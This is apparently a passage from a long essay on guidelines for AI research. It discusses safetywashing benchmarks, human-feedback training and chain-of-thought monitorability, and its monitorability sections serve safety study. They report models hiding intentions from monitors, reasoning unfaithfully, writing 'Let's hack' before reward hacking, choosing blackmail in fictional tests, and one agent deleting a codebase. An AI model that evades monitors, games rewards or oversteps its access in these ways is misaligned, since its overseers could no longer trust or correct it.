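In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed replacing some of this judgement with measurement. Researchers who claim to have made AI safer should measure how much their method improves both a safety metric and general capabilities, such as accuracy on standard tasks. If both improve, the research has a capability externality, and its overall effect on safety is unclear. Hendrycks and Mazeika wanted safety research to improve the balance between safety and capabilities, preferably without changing general capabilities much.

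Their worked example was anomaly detection, in which a model flags inputs unlike those it learned from. The usual score is the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen unusual image as stranger than a randomly chosen ordinary one. More accurate image classifiers tend to score better, so a team could report progress on anomaly detection when it had only built a better classifier. But some methods improve detection without much change in accuracy. Such methods seem necessary, because if the usual trend continued, even a classifier with perfect accuracy would score only about 88 per cent on anomaly detection.

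The comparison can be written as a formula:

differential gain = Δs − β × Δc

Here Δs is the improvement in the safety score, Δc is the improvement in capability, and β is how much the safety score usually rises with each point of capability. Suppose β is 0.5 and a new method raises detection by 6 points and accuracy by 2. The accuracy gain would ordinarily raise detection by 1 point, so the differential gain is 5 points. A method that raises detection by 3 points and accuracy by 6 has a differential gain of zero.

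Researchers can also use the same reasoning to redesign a line of research. Hendrycks and Mazeika split truthfulness into accuracy, calibration (being as confident as the evidence warrants) and honesty. Greater accuracy makes a model more capable, so they advised safety researchers to work on calibration and honesty instead.

Some people think this advice gives up too much. *Confused why a "capabilities research is good for alignment progress" position isn't discussed more*, a LessWrong post, argues that people can't learn to control advanced AI without knowing how it works, which they find out by building it. For example, safety researchers could not experiment on large language models until someone had made them. The post adds that progress may be slower now than it would be later, when computers are faster, so starting early could give safety researchers more time with the relevant kind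 of system. One reader used invented numbers to ask whether it is better to have ten years with the final design visible only in the last two, or six years with it visible throughout. Another doubted that early capabilities research makes progress more gradual, because the necessary hardware may already exist.

Hendrycks and Mazeika argued that many neglected safety problems need no new capabilities, and that safety researchers can wait for others to advance capabilities and then use the results. This is good advice for someone deciding what to work on next, since capabilities research already has enough people. It is less useful as advice to everyone, because if capabilities researchers followed it too, safety researchers would have fewer new systems to study.

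Measurement is also a limited basis for guidelines. Researchers can test a finished method, but a guideline is most useful before the method exists. A test on today's benchmarks will not detect an idea that becomes powerful only in combination with another, and it does not measure commercial effects. For example, a safer product may sell better and attract investment even if its accuracy has not changed.

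### Correlating safety with capability

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues examined which safety benchmarks mostly measure general capability. Such benchmarks make it easy to present an ordinary capability improvement as progress on safety, a practice the researchers called safetywashing.

The calculation has three steps. They first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and rescaled each benchmark to have the same average and spread. Next, they found the weighted combination of the 12 scores on which the models differed most, known as the first principal component. This one number accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation between the models, and they used it as each model's capability score. Finally, they compared the models' order by capability with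 their order on each safety benchmark, using Spearman's rank correlation. When there are no ties, the formula is:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. For example, if five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety, the squared differences add up to 4 and the correlation is 0.8, or 80 per cent. A correlation of 100 per cent means the two orders are identical, and −100 per cent means one reverses the other.

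For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40 per cent as low. They also calculated correlations with the computing power used in training, for models where they could estimate it. In this selection of their results for chat models, a higher benchmark score always means a safer model:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability (%) | Correlation with training compute (%) |
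|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts; used in research on supervising advanced AI | 88.8 | 91.6 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2 | 81.6 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2 | 83.1 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7 | 79.8 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2 | 34.2 |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −31.4 | −15.2 |
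| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventures | −49.9 | −31.6 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8 | −66.8 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5 | −91.1 |

Around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability, and the choice of metric could determine whether a benchmark was. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, is the average squared gap between a model's stated probability and the actual outcome, so lower is better. If two models are both perfectly calibrated, one that is always 60 per cent confident and right 60 per cent of the time scores 0.24, while one that is always 90 per cent confident and right 90 per cent of the time scores 0.09. The Brier score therefore rewards accuracy as well as calibration. Its correlation with accuracy across language models was 95.5 per cent, compared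 with 20.1 per cent for a measure of calibration error alone.

A high correlation means that more capable models also do better on the safety benchmark, but research on that problem may not make models more capable. The correlations therefore don't directly measure capability externalities. They are better evidence of which problems will shrink as companies build larger models. Ren and colleagues advised safety researchers to concentrate on problems that will persist or get worse. By that standard, sycophancy and knowledge of weapons deserve more attention than common misconceptions. However, a problem that larger models will eventually solve may still need work if it could cause harm before then.

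Ren and colleagues also concluded that verbal arguments are a poor way to predict which safety problems are distinct from capability. They listed plausible arguments on both sides for several research areas and showed that results differed even within an area. For example, models that were better at recognising moral norms were not better at behaving ethically. But they did not ask experts to predict the correlations beforehand, so the paper doesn't establish how often an informed judge would be wrong. They skipped the arguments about weapons knowledge because the answer was obvious, and the results were as they expected.

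### What later studies found

Later studies support the general warning but make the individual correlations look less certain. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models. One of them, R-Judge, asks a model to decide whether records of an agent's actions are safe. Scores on R-Judge had a 0.71 correlation with general knowledge when Wang and colleagues gave equal weight to safe and unsafe records, but only a 0.16 correlation when they counted just the safe ones. The correlation for safe records had been 0.85 when they had tested only nine models. An apparent trade-off between two safety benchmarks, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, disappeared when they tested 18.

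*Safetywashing* used a larger sample, but 26 models is still not many. If a benchmark had no real connection with capability, chance alone would often produce correlations of about 20 per cent in either direction. Several of the models also come from the same developers, so they are not independent. Correlations near 80 or 90 per cent are probably too high to be explained this way, but it would be unwise to base a guideline on whether a benchmark falls just above or below 40.

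The safety benchmarks also give inconsistent results. Wang and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, was the most reluctant to carry out harmful tasks but the worst at recognising harmless records, clearing only 4 per cent of them. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that those meant to test the same capability ranked models consistently, while those meant to test the same aspect of safety did not. It cautions that many safety concepts may simply have several dimensions. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused the data and code from *Safetywashing* and found little correlation among most of the benchmarks that had passed the test. The exceptions were three benchmarks for resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to defeat a model's safeguards.

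None of these studies repeats the whole original calculation on newer models, but two bear on its finding that some safety problems don't improve with capability. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how inclined models are to use dangerous capabilities, reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a popular ranking of general language ability. Wang and colleagues found that more knowledgeable models were somewhat more likely to choose blackmail or leaking in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44 between knowledge and avoiding such conduct. Anyone judging a line of research therefore can't assume that advancing capabilities will also improve safety, or that a gain on one safety benchmark will carry over to another.

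### The dispute over human feedback

The most contested case is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that AI companies use to turn language models into chatbots. People compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, then learns to give each answer a score, r, that predicts those choices:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

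If answer A scores 2 points more than answer B, for example, the reward model predicts that people will prefer A about 88 per cent of the time. Developers then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for differing too much from the original model.

Safety researchers helped develop the method because people find it hard to write down exactly what they want from an AI system, but easier to recognise it. If developers can control what a system is trying to do, it is less likely to pursue something nobody wants. The method also clearly improves capabilities. In 2022, OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. The method is also very general, because it works on almost any task where people can compare results.

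Hendrycks and Mazeika objected that people prefer smarter models, so training on preferences over tasks such as summarising and coding can amount to making models more intelligent. They suggested modelling lasting human values instead, such as friendship and knowledge. This alternative also needs checking, since later results for ETHICS showed that scores on a test of moral knowledge can track capability closely. Critch gave preference learning 1 out of 10 for helpfulness. He thought that getting one AI system to serve one person would not be enough to prevent catastrophe in a world with many people and many systems.

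Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method, defended the work in a 2023 post, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He considered human feedback the simplest plausible approach to alignment, and thought researchers needed to get it working before they could study harder problems, such as how to evaluate actions that people don't understand. He thought it had done little to speed up AI, because training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and companies would have adopted human feedback once it became important to their profits. He also thought that avoiding it would have led people to underestimate AI for longer, making later progress more abrupt. He did not claim that all research on human feedback was good for safety.

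Good evidence supports Christiano's point that others would have done the work. Hendrycks and Mazeika themselves noted that search engines, advertisers and translation services already used human feedback. But if the method would have arrived anyway, so would its safety benefits, and the research deserves less credit as well as less blame. Its remaining value is that safety researchers developed the method early, with harder problems in mind.

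The evidence on safety is mixed. Ren and colleagues found that calibration error was 11.5 per cent higher on average in chat models than in base models, which have not yet been trained to converse. Sycophancy increased with capability in chat models, but almost as strongly in base models, so human feedback can't fully explain the increase. *Confused why a "capabilities research is good for alignment progress" position isn't discussed more* raises the concern that a system rewarded for answers that look good will eventually learn to produce wrong answers that look good. A reader replied that people also reward one another for appearing friendly, yet many people really are friendly.

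The method's influence on other research is just as hard to judge. Christiano hoped it would lead to ways of supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors. That field is called scalable oversight, and according to Ren and colleagues, researchers increasingly use the name for work that improves performance in mathematics.

A careful judge in 2017 could probably have predicted that human feedback would make AI more useful and that companies would want it. It is much less clear whether that judge should have discouraged the research, because the answer depends on how much sooner the work brought powerful AI and whether a more gradual arrival is safer. People still disagree about both after seeing the results. A sensible guideline would have judged the parts of this research separately. It would have encouraged work on supervising tasks that people can't easily check and left improvements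 in everyday helpfulness to the companies that profit from them.

### The transformer in 2017

The transformer is a harder test, because its inventors were not trying to affect safety. They introduced it in a 2017 paper, *Attention Is All You Need*, mainly as a better way to translate between languages. They also tested it on analysing the grammar of English sentences and said they planned to try it on images, audio and video. Almost all leading language models now descend from it.

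Someone assessing "Attention Is All You Need" could have found some warning signs in it. The transformer processes the words of a text in parallel, which suits modern chips, and the largest version took only three and a half days to train on eight of them. A method that used computing power well and was not specific to translation was likely to become more powerful as computers improved.

But many other new methods also looked general and efficient. Suppose that 1 in 500 new designs will transform the field, and that a judge correctly flags 90 per cent of those but wrongly flags 10 per cent of the rest. Out of 500 designs, the judge would flag about 51, and fewer than 1 in 50 of those would be transformative. Discouraging all of them would hold back a lot of harmless research. These numbers are invented, but the problem arises whenever important breakthroughs are rare.

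Predicting when the danger might come would also have been very hard. Critch and Krueger cite a 2016 survey in which AI researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 45 years. Respondents from Asia expected this in 30 years and those from North America in 74. That 44-year gap is large enough to change whether a guideline should treat a line of research as urgent.

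Judging a line of research requires comparing it with what researchers would otherwise build, so even a perfect forecast of the transformer's success would not have settled whether to encourage it. Language models that work through problems in readable text may be easier to supervise than the game-playing agents that worried many safety researchers at the time. But the transformer may also have greatly reduced the computing power needed for powerful AI, leaving less time to prepare. It is still unclear which effect matters more. In 2017, nobody could have justified more than a general warning about methods that become more generally capable when given more computing power.

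### When a rough judgement is better than none

The usual reply to these difficulties is that people have to choose research topics anyway. Funders who refuse to judge which lines are dangerous will still fund some and reject others, and companies will choose whatever they expect to be profitable. A rough judgement about safety is therefore useful if it improves on those choices.

How accurate it must be depends on the stakes. Suppose that following a guideline does an amount of good, G, if the judgement is right and an amount of harm, L, if it is wrong. If p is the probability that it is right, following the guideline is better than ignoring it when:

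p > L / (G + L)

If a correct judgement does as much good as a mistake does harm, any accuracy above 50 per cent is enough. If a mistake does three times as much harm as a correct judgement does good, the judge must be right more than 75 per cent of the time. Changing direction also brings losses, such as time spent retraining and abandoned projects. If a correct judgement gains 10 units, a mistake loses 10, and the change itself loses 2, the required accuracy rises from 50 to 60 per cent.

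Rough judgements are most useful when mistakes are easy to correct. Advising a new doctoral student to choose one of two equally interesting topics needs little evidence, but urging a whole field to abandon a method needs a lot. People writing guidelines can also leave out any line of research they are unsure about. They are more likely to be right about a broad category of work, such as research that gives models detailed knowledge of pathogens, than about a single neural network design.

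A guideline that many researchers will follow needs better evidence than private advice does. When a thousand researchers judge for themselves, some of their mistakes cancel out, but if they all follow one guideline, they all repeat any mistake in it. The guideline's writers therefore have reason to keep some people working on alternatives.

A rough judgement is no better than none if the judge can't tell whether a line of research does more good than harm, as was arguably the case with the transformer. It can be worse than none if the judge is overconfident, and the only way to detect overconfidence is to compare past predictions with what happened. Critch is one of the few writers on this subject to have made predictions precise enough for that, by scoring how neglected each area would be in 2030.

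## The recommendation to keep AI reasoning readable

In July 2025, 41 researchers asked AI companies to track the monitorability of their models' chains of thought and to protect it before new designs removed it (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*). A chain of thought is the text that a model writes while working towards an answer. Monitorability is how far someone can read a model's intentions and conduct from what it writes or does.

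Of the 41 authors, 24 worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta or Amazon. They included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. Most of the others came from universities, independent safety groups and the UK government's AI Security Institute. None worked at xAI or a Chinese developer. All 41 signed as individuals, so the paper did not commit any company to anything.

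Korbak and colleagues made three requests of frontier developers:

- Develop standard tests of monitorability.
- Once credible tests exist, publish the results in system cards, the safety documents that companies release with their models.
- Weigh the results alongside other evidence when deciding whether to train or release a model.

The paper gave examples of how a company might act on the third request. If monitorability fell during training, the company might return to an earlier version of the model. A company considering a design without a readable chain of thought might decide whether to proceed, then record its reasons if it released the model. A company might also accept a small loss of monitorability for a large gain in alignment. The paper didn't set a minimum score or rule out any design.

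One author, Bowen Baker of OpenAI, described the paper as "a mechanism to get more research and attention on this topic", according to Futurism's *Black Boxed In*. The recommendation could achieve that without stopping anyone's work.

### Why the text reveals some of the reasoning

A transformer passes each token (a word or part of a word) through a fixed stack of layers. Information can move up the stack and across to later tokens, but it can't return to a lower layer except through the text. To carry out a calculation with more steps than the stack has layers, the model has to write something down and read it back. Counting each layer as one step, a model with L layers that writes T tokens has these limits:

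longest calculation without writing = L

longest calculation with writing = T × L

A model with 100 layers can do at most 100 steps in a row without using its text, and at most 100,000 if it writes 1,000 tokens. A model that needs longer calculations to plan something harmful would therefore have to do part of the work in its text. People can usually understand that text because the model first learned to write from human writing, but the design doesn't guarantee this.

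Models also tend to write down reasoning that they could have done silently. Some wrote "Let's hack" before exploiting flaws in their training tasks. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, used this tendency to catch cheating on programming tasks. A weaker model that read the chain of thought could be far more effective at this than one that saw only actions and answers. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model*, reports that reading the chains of thought also helped investigators work out what OpenAI's agents had done in the attack on Hugging Face.

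A model's written reasoning is an incomplete record of how it reached its answer. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic's researchers gave models hints about the answers to questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39 per cent of the time.

A plausible chain of thought can also mislead its reader. In a simulation by the UK AI Security Institute, a monitoring model missed 19 per cent of rule violations when it read only the record of actions and 51 per cent when it also read the full reasoning. Exame notes that OpenAI's system card omits both the number of records and an explanation, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Korbak and colleagues had recommended monitoring alongside other safety methods and warned that harmless-looking text is not strong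 evidence that a model is safe.

### Reasoning in vectors instead of words

A model represents information internally as vectors, which are lists of numbers. Writing a token discards most of that information. A choice among 100,000 tokens carries at most about 17 bits, while a vector of 5,000 sixteen-bit numbers can hold 80,000 bits. Some researchers therefore feed the vector straight back into the model, a method called latent reasoning. After T rounds, a model with L layers could have done T × L steps of calculation without writing any readable text.

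The looped transformer, also called recurrent depth, is a more modest change. It sends each token through the same block of layers several times before the model writes anything. If a block of k layers runs r times, the longest calculation without writing becomes:

L + (r − 1) × k

For a 100-layer model that runs a block of 50 layers three times, this is 200 steps. The limit is higher but still fixed, however much text the model writes. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a LessWrong post, makes this distinction but still describes looping as a step towards models that do more of their reasoning where people can't read it.

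Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, thought people had exaggerated the danger. His example was Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small model that runs its 22 layers twice and so has the depth of a 44-layer model without the extra weights. An ordinary 44-layer model could do just as much silent calculation. This is a good objection to treating all looping as dangerous, but it also means a guideline can't protect readable reasoning just by forbidding loops.

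The main commercial attraction is lower cost. Kahn reports studies in which looped transformers matched standard ones while using 50 to 90 per cent less computing power, at a time when business customers were complaining about their AI bills. Hiding part of the reasoning also makes it harder to distil a model, or train a cheaper one on its outputs. American companies have accused Chinese competitors of distilling their models. A company may therefore have two good business reasons to adopt a design that safety researchers dislike.

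Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has proposed that companies disclose how much hidden reasoning their designs allow. Its paper *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* sets out a way to estimate this amount, based on a measure from Google DeepMind. Opaque serial depth is roughly the longest calculation a model can do without putting it into words. A guideline that used this measure could apply to loops, extra layers and latent reasoning alike, and companies would not have to argue about what each design is called.

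### Rewarding the way reasoning looks

A company can also lose readable reasoning without changing the model's design. Developers usually train reasoning models by rewarding correct final answers and leaving the text before them alone. They could instead reward both:

reward = quality of the answer + λ × appearance of the reasoning

λ sets how much the appearance of the reasoning counts in training. If training penalises text that reveals bad intentions, a model can earn a higher reward either by behaving better or by leaving those intentions out of the text, and the developer may not be able to tell which it did. Baker and colleagues warned about this in March 2025, four months before the joint recommendation.

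Companies have ordinary reasons to reward models for how their reasoning looks. Shorter reasoning costs less and gives customers faster answers. Offensive reasoning that customers can see may embarrass the company or create legal problems. Korbak and colleagues expected that showing the chain of thought to users would increase this pressure, so they made no recommendation on whether to show it.

Leaving the reasoning text alone during training may not be enough to keep it readable. The same weights often produce both the reasoning and the answer, so training a model to give pleasant answers can also change how it reasons in text. Even training that rewards only correct answers might make the text drift away from ordinary English, because the reward doesn't depend on whether people can understand it.

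On the other hand, some training on the chain of thought may be good for safety. It could teach models to reason in safer ways, which is why Korbak and colleagues did not want companies to preserve monitorability at any cost. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, went further and proposed training models to write more informative reasoning. Their reward depends on mutual information, which measures how much reading the chain of thought, C, reduces uncertainty about the model's output, O:

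I(C; O) = H(O) − H(O | C)

H(O) is the uncertainty about O before reading the reasoning, and H(O | C) is the uncertainty afterwards. For example, if a model is equally likely to approve or reject a request, H(O) is 1 bit. The reasoning provides the whole bit if it makes the decision certain, and no information if it fits both decisions equally well.

Bakker and Anwar tested the method on three kinds of model whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, and monitorability improved in all three. The reward doesn't use a monitor, so a model gains nothing by learning to satisfy one. But the reward still puts direct pressure on the chain of thought, and success on test models doesn't show that the method would work on a frontier system. A guideline could recommend this line of research instead of only telling developers what to avoid.

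### What companies measured

The first request, for better tests, got the quickest response. In October 2025, *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposed inexpensive ways to measure legibility (whether the text is understandable) and coverage (how much of the relevant reasoning it contains). Any capable language model can apply these measures using a published prompt.

OpenAI followed in December with tests of how well a monitor can predict features of a model's behaviour, such as deception. *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reported that models that think for longer tend to be easier to monitor, and that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not appear to reduce monitorability much on average. But on certain tasks that models could complete with less reasoning, their written reasoning got shorter during training and monitorability fell.

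The tests also showed that a smaller model that reasons at length can match a larger one that reasons briefly. The smaller model is easier to monitor but needs more computing power to run. OpenAI called this extra computing a monitorability tax. As an invented example, suppose the large model writes 1,000 tokens at 4 units of computing each, and the small one writes 10,000 at 1 unit each. The readable option then uses 10,000 units instead of 4,000. A company that serves millions of customers would notice even a much smaller difference.

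OpenAI's findings were still encouraging in March 2026, when its *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* treated this weakness as reassuring for safety. In April, OpenAI released the data and code for its tests, invited other developers to report their own results, and added results to the system cards of older models, going back to o3. Publishing results from the same tests for several generations of models makes a decline much harder to overlook.

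### Keeping graders away from the reasoning

OpenAI's stated practice is to hide the chain of thought from automated graders, the models that score outputs during training, so that a model is not penalised for revealing bad intentions. In May 2026, the company disclosed that it had accidentally broken this rule in training that affected some released models. It had fixed the faulty reward systems and found no clear evidence of reduced monitorability, according to the announcement reproduced in CommunityOne's *Accidental CoT Grading Analysis*.

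Redwood Research's external review, *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. The episode is evidence that OpenAI took the practice seriously, since it looked for its own breaches and reported one. It also shows that a company can intend to follow such a rule and still break it, because large training systems have many graders.

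Anthropic has described a narrower practice. According to Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026), it uses a monitor to search its training data for cases where models cheat to obtain rewards, and says it does not train its models against that monitor. Diario TI found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all rely on reading their models' reasoning and all consider this fragile.

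### GPT-6 Astra

In early September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in its new model, GPT-6 Astra. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if so, the company seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry", Kahn reported. Pachocki replied that OpenAI had limited the looping so that the reasoning remained legible. He put the depth of OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, "within a factor of two of GPT-4", according to *What Is a Looped Transformer?*, a guide to the design. If he is right, Astra's capacity for latent reasoning is far from unlimited.

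On 3 September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in the company's own tests. The system card called the change a "substantial decrease", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. It could sometimes evade monitoring when testers told it to.

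OpenAI argued that Astra was nevertheless better aligned. In a simulation using more than 54,000 of the company's coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The 2025 recommendation allowed this kind of trade-off. But the two findings are hard to weigh separately. If the flags depended partly on the chain of thought, a less readable model would receive fewer flags even if it behaved no better.

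Three days later, Pachocki (2026) discussed the problem more generally in *An Alien Mind*. He said OpenAI's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring was "progressively diminishing" (quoted in Tech Brew), partly because models had become better at manipulating how they put their thoughts into words. According to a LessWrong summary, *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us*, he also thought that people can steer progress in capabilities.

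### When ordinary progress is the cause

Pachocki had already told critics that the main difficulties would not come from changes in architecture. OpenAI supported this claim in November with OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), a study of two indirect signs of trouble. One is how well a model performs without writing out its reasoning, and the other is how well it can control what it writes. Some architectural changes improved silent reasoning, but so did lower perplexity, the standard measure of how well a newly trained language model predicts text:

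perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens in a test text and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is 8 if the model always gives the correct token a probability of one in eight, and 4 if it always gives it one in four. Developers try to lower perplexity because doing so makes models better at almost everything.

Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could also increase a model's control over its chain of thought. OpenAI called both measures imperfect but expected models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collected further evidence that models that predict text better can also do more without writing out their reasoning. The post asked every frontier company to publish this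 relationship for its own models, as OpenAI had done.

These results make the guideline harder to write. Korbak and colleagues listed new architectures as one of several threats, and a company can postpone or limit those while still building better models. But it can't avoid lower perplexity without giving up one of the main ways models improve. Advocates of halting can reasonably argue that steering between designs only postpones the loss of readable reasoning, and that developers should stop training more capable models until they have another reliable way to oversee them.

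Someone who prefers steering could answer that companies can still choose smaller models with longer reasoning, or train for more informative text. Both would help for a while, but the first costs money on every request, and the second has not yet been shown to work on frontier models. Even with both, developers would still need ways to check a model's alignment beyond reading its chain of thought. OpenAI said that the Astra results underscored the importance of developing them.

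### Did the recommendation change anything?

Much of the recommendation described what OpenAI was already doing. Five of the people who signed the July recommendation, including Baker and Pachocki, had also co-written OpenAI's March 2025 paper on monitoring. Pachocki said during the Astra dispute that the company had worked to preserve and use chain-of-thought monitoring since its first reasoning models. So the practice of keeping graders away from the reasoning text is poor evidence that the recommendation influenced anyone.

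Published measurements are better evidence. Within five months of the recommendation, OpenAI had published a set of tests, and within ten it had put results into its system cards, as Korbak and colleagues had asked. The same people might have done this work without a joint paper. Tomek Korbak had moved from the UK AI Security Institute to OpenAI by November 2025, when he gave the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025). The paper probably helped turn a research interest into an expected part of a company's safety reporting, though nobody can observe what OpenAI would have published without it.

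The expectation then proved useful to critics. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that some of the people who argued over Astra had signed the same paper, so they could argue about OpenAI's results without first having to agree that monitorability mattered. She added that the EU's code of practice turns the requested report into a filing to the EU's AI Office.

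There is much less evidence that the recommendation changed the design of models. OpenAI says it limited the looping in Astra, which would be a sacrifice if more looping would have made the model cheaper or better. But it released the model even though monitorability had fallen, and doing so was consistent with the recommendation. A company could follow all three requests and still publish a lower score with each model until nobody could read its models' reasoning.

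By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described evaluating monitorability during training and before deployment. To change designs, a guideline would also need to set a minimum score or a maximum amount of hidden reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, who signed the 2025 paper and now runs a forecasting group, asked Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard, arguing that others might go further with such designs even if OpenAI did not. A fixed limit would keep rivals from undercutting a cautious company if they all accepted it, but it could also block the kinds of training on reasoning that Korbak and colleagues thought might make models safer.

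## Recommendations to build less autonomous or less general systems

Readable reasoning helps people supervise powerful AI systems that companies have already decided to build. Other recommendations concern what to build in the first place, and advise researchers to leave out one of the qualities that would make a system hard to control, such as the ability to act unsupervised or to take on almost any task.

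### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) broke AGI down into three properties: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope) and intelligence (competence at tasks). Aguirre is a physicist affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technology. He expected the worst dangers from systems with high levels of all three properties. Such a system could do what the most capable people do, but faster and in many copies, so it could replace people and would be very hard to stop.

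Systems that lack at least one of the properties are easier to control. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program, predicts the shapes of proteins better than any person can, but it can do nothing else. A self-driving car acts independently, but only on roads. Aguirre advised developers to keep building systems like these, which he called Tool AI, and to avoid building systems that have all the properties. He didn't claim that tools are harmless, and compared the choice to one between a chainsaw and a pet tiger. Developers could also connect several limited tools into a more capable system, as long as people could follow what passed between the parts. Unlike MacAskill's plan, which would restrict particular capabilities, Aguirre's would restrict the combination of properties.

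The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) turned the analysis into a score, with one point for each property that a system has to a high degree. AlphaFold scores 1, as does GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model that was general but often wrong. OpenAI's later model o3 scores 2 because it was general and could answer science questions at a doctoral level.

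Systems with more points would face stricter rules. A one-point system would need safety audits. For a two-point system, the company would have to register the training and show with numbers that the risk of major harm was acceptably low. For a three-point system, it would have to prove mathematically that people could control the system and that the system would never resist being switched off. A month later, Aguirre slightly relaxed the three-point requirement, asking instead for a structured argument that the risk would stay within set bounds.

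Both versions also prohibit any system that takes more than 10²⁷ FLOP to train or runs at more than 10²⁰ FLOP per second, until countries agree to lift the cap. The proposal therefore combines steering below the cap with a halt above it. MIRI's proposed cap on new training runs is 1,000 times lower. Aguirre wanted a halt because he thought nobody could control a superintelligence. He also expected that the race to build one would concentrate power and perhaps start a war, even if researchers solved the alignment problem.

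Aguirre conceded in a footnote that the three properties are hard to separate, because greatly increasing one tends to increase the others. The link between intelligence and autonomy is partly arithmetic. If a system gets each step of a task right 97 per cent of the time, it completes a 20-step task only 54 per cent of the time (0.97 to the 20th power), so someone has to watch it. At 99.5 per cent accuracy per step, it completes 90 per cent of such tasks. Researchers who aim only for better answers may therefore also make the system much more useful without supervision.

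### Research directions from Singapore

In May 2026, more than 100 people from 13 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. Their consensus includes Aguirre's diagram of the overlap and a research direction for limiting each property. Contributors came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. The Chinese companies' involvement matters because no one from a Chinese developer signed the 2025 paper about readable reasoning. However, the steering committee included Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Yoshua Bengio, who already favoured limits of this kind, so the consensus is not independent support for the analysis.

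To limit autonomy, the contributors recommended work on sandboxing, or confining a system to an environment where it can do little damage. In July 2025, an AI agent deleted a software company's entire codebase, and a sandbox might have contained the mistake. But agents are useful largely because they can reach real files and accounts, so a strict sandbox also removes much of their value.

To limit generality, the guidelines recommended machine unlearning, which is meant to suppress a model's knowledge of a dangerous subject. Unlearning makes models safer but less useful for some legitimate purposes, and people can often undo it. Even the best tamper-resistant methods withstood only several hundred steps of further training by an attacker. Filtering the original training data worked better. In one experiment, removing text about biological hazards made a model more than ten times as resistant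 to relearning the material as methods applied after training did. Neither method makes a model much less general, though, since a chatbot with no knowledge of pathogens can still write software, draft contracts and plan a holiday.

One recommendation is to limit a system's intelligence by matching the model to the difficulty and danger of the job. Many people use chatbots to look up facts or summarise documents, which doesn't take a frontier model. Using weaker models for these tasks would also save companies money, which gives them another reason to do it. But a weak model offers only partial protection, because someone can split a harmful task into questions that each look harmless.

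The contributors judged that methods for avoiding hazardous capabilities are not always reliable or competitive in practice. They also found that methods for putting a numerical limit on the chance of dangerous behaviour are not yet practical for frontier systems. The Future of Life Institute would require such a limit for every system with two points, so on this evidence its rule would block many existing models until the methods improve. The Singapore consensus did not recommend that anyone stop building agents, and a companion report sets out ten principles for managing them, including giving each agent as little access as its task allows.

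### Scientist AI

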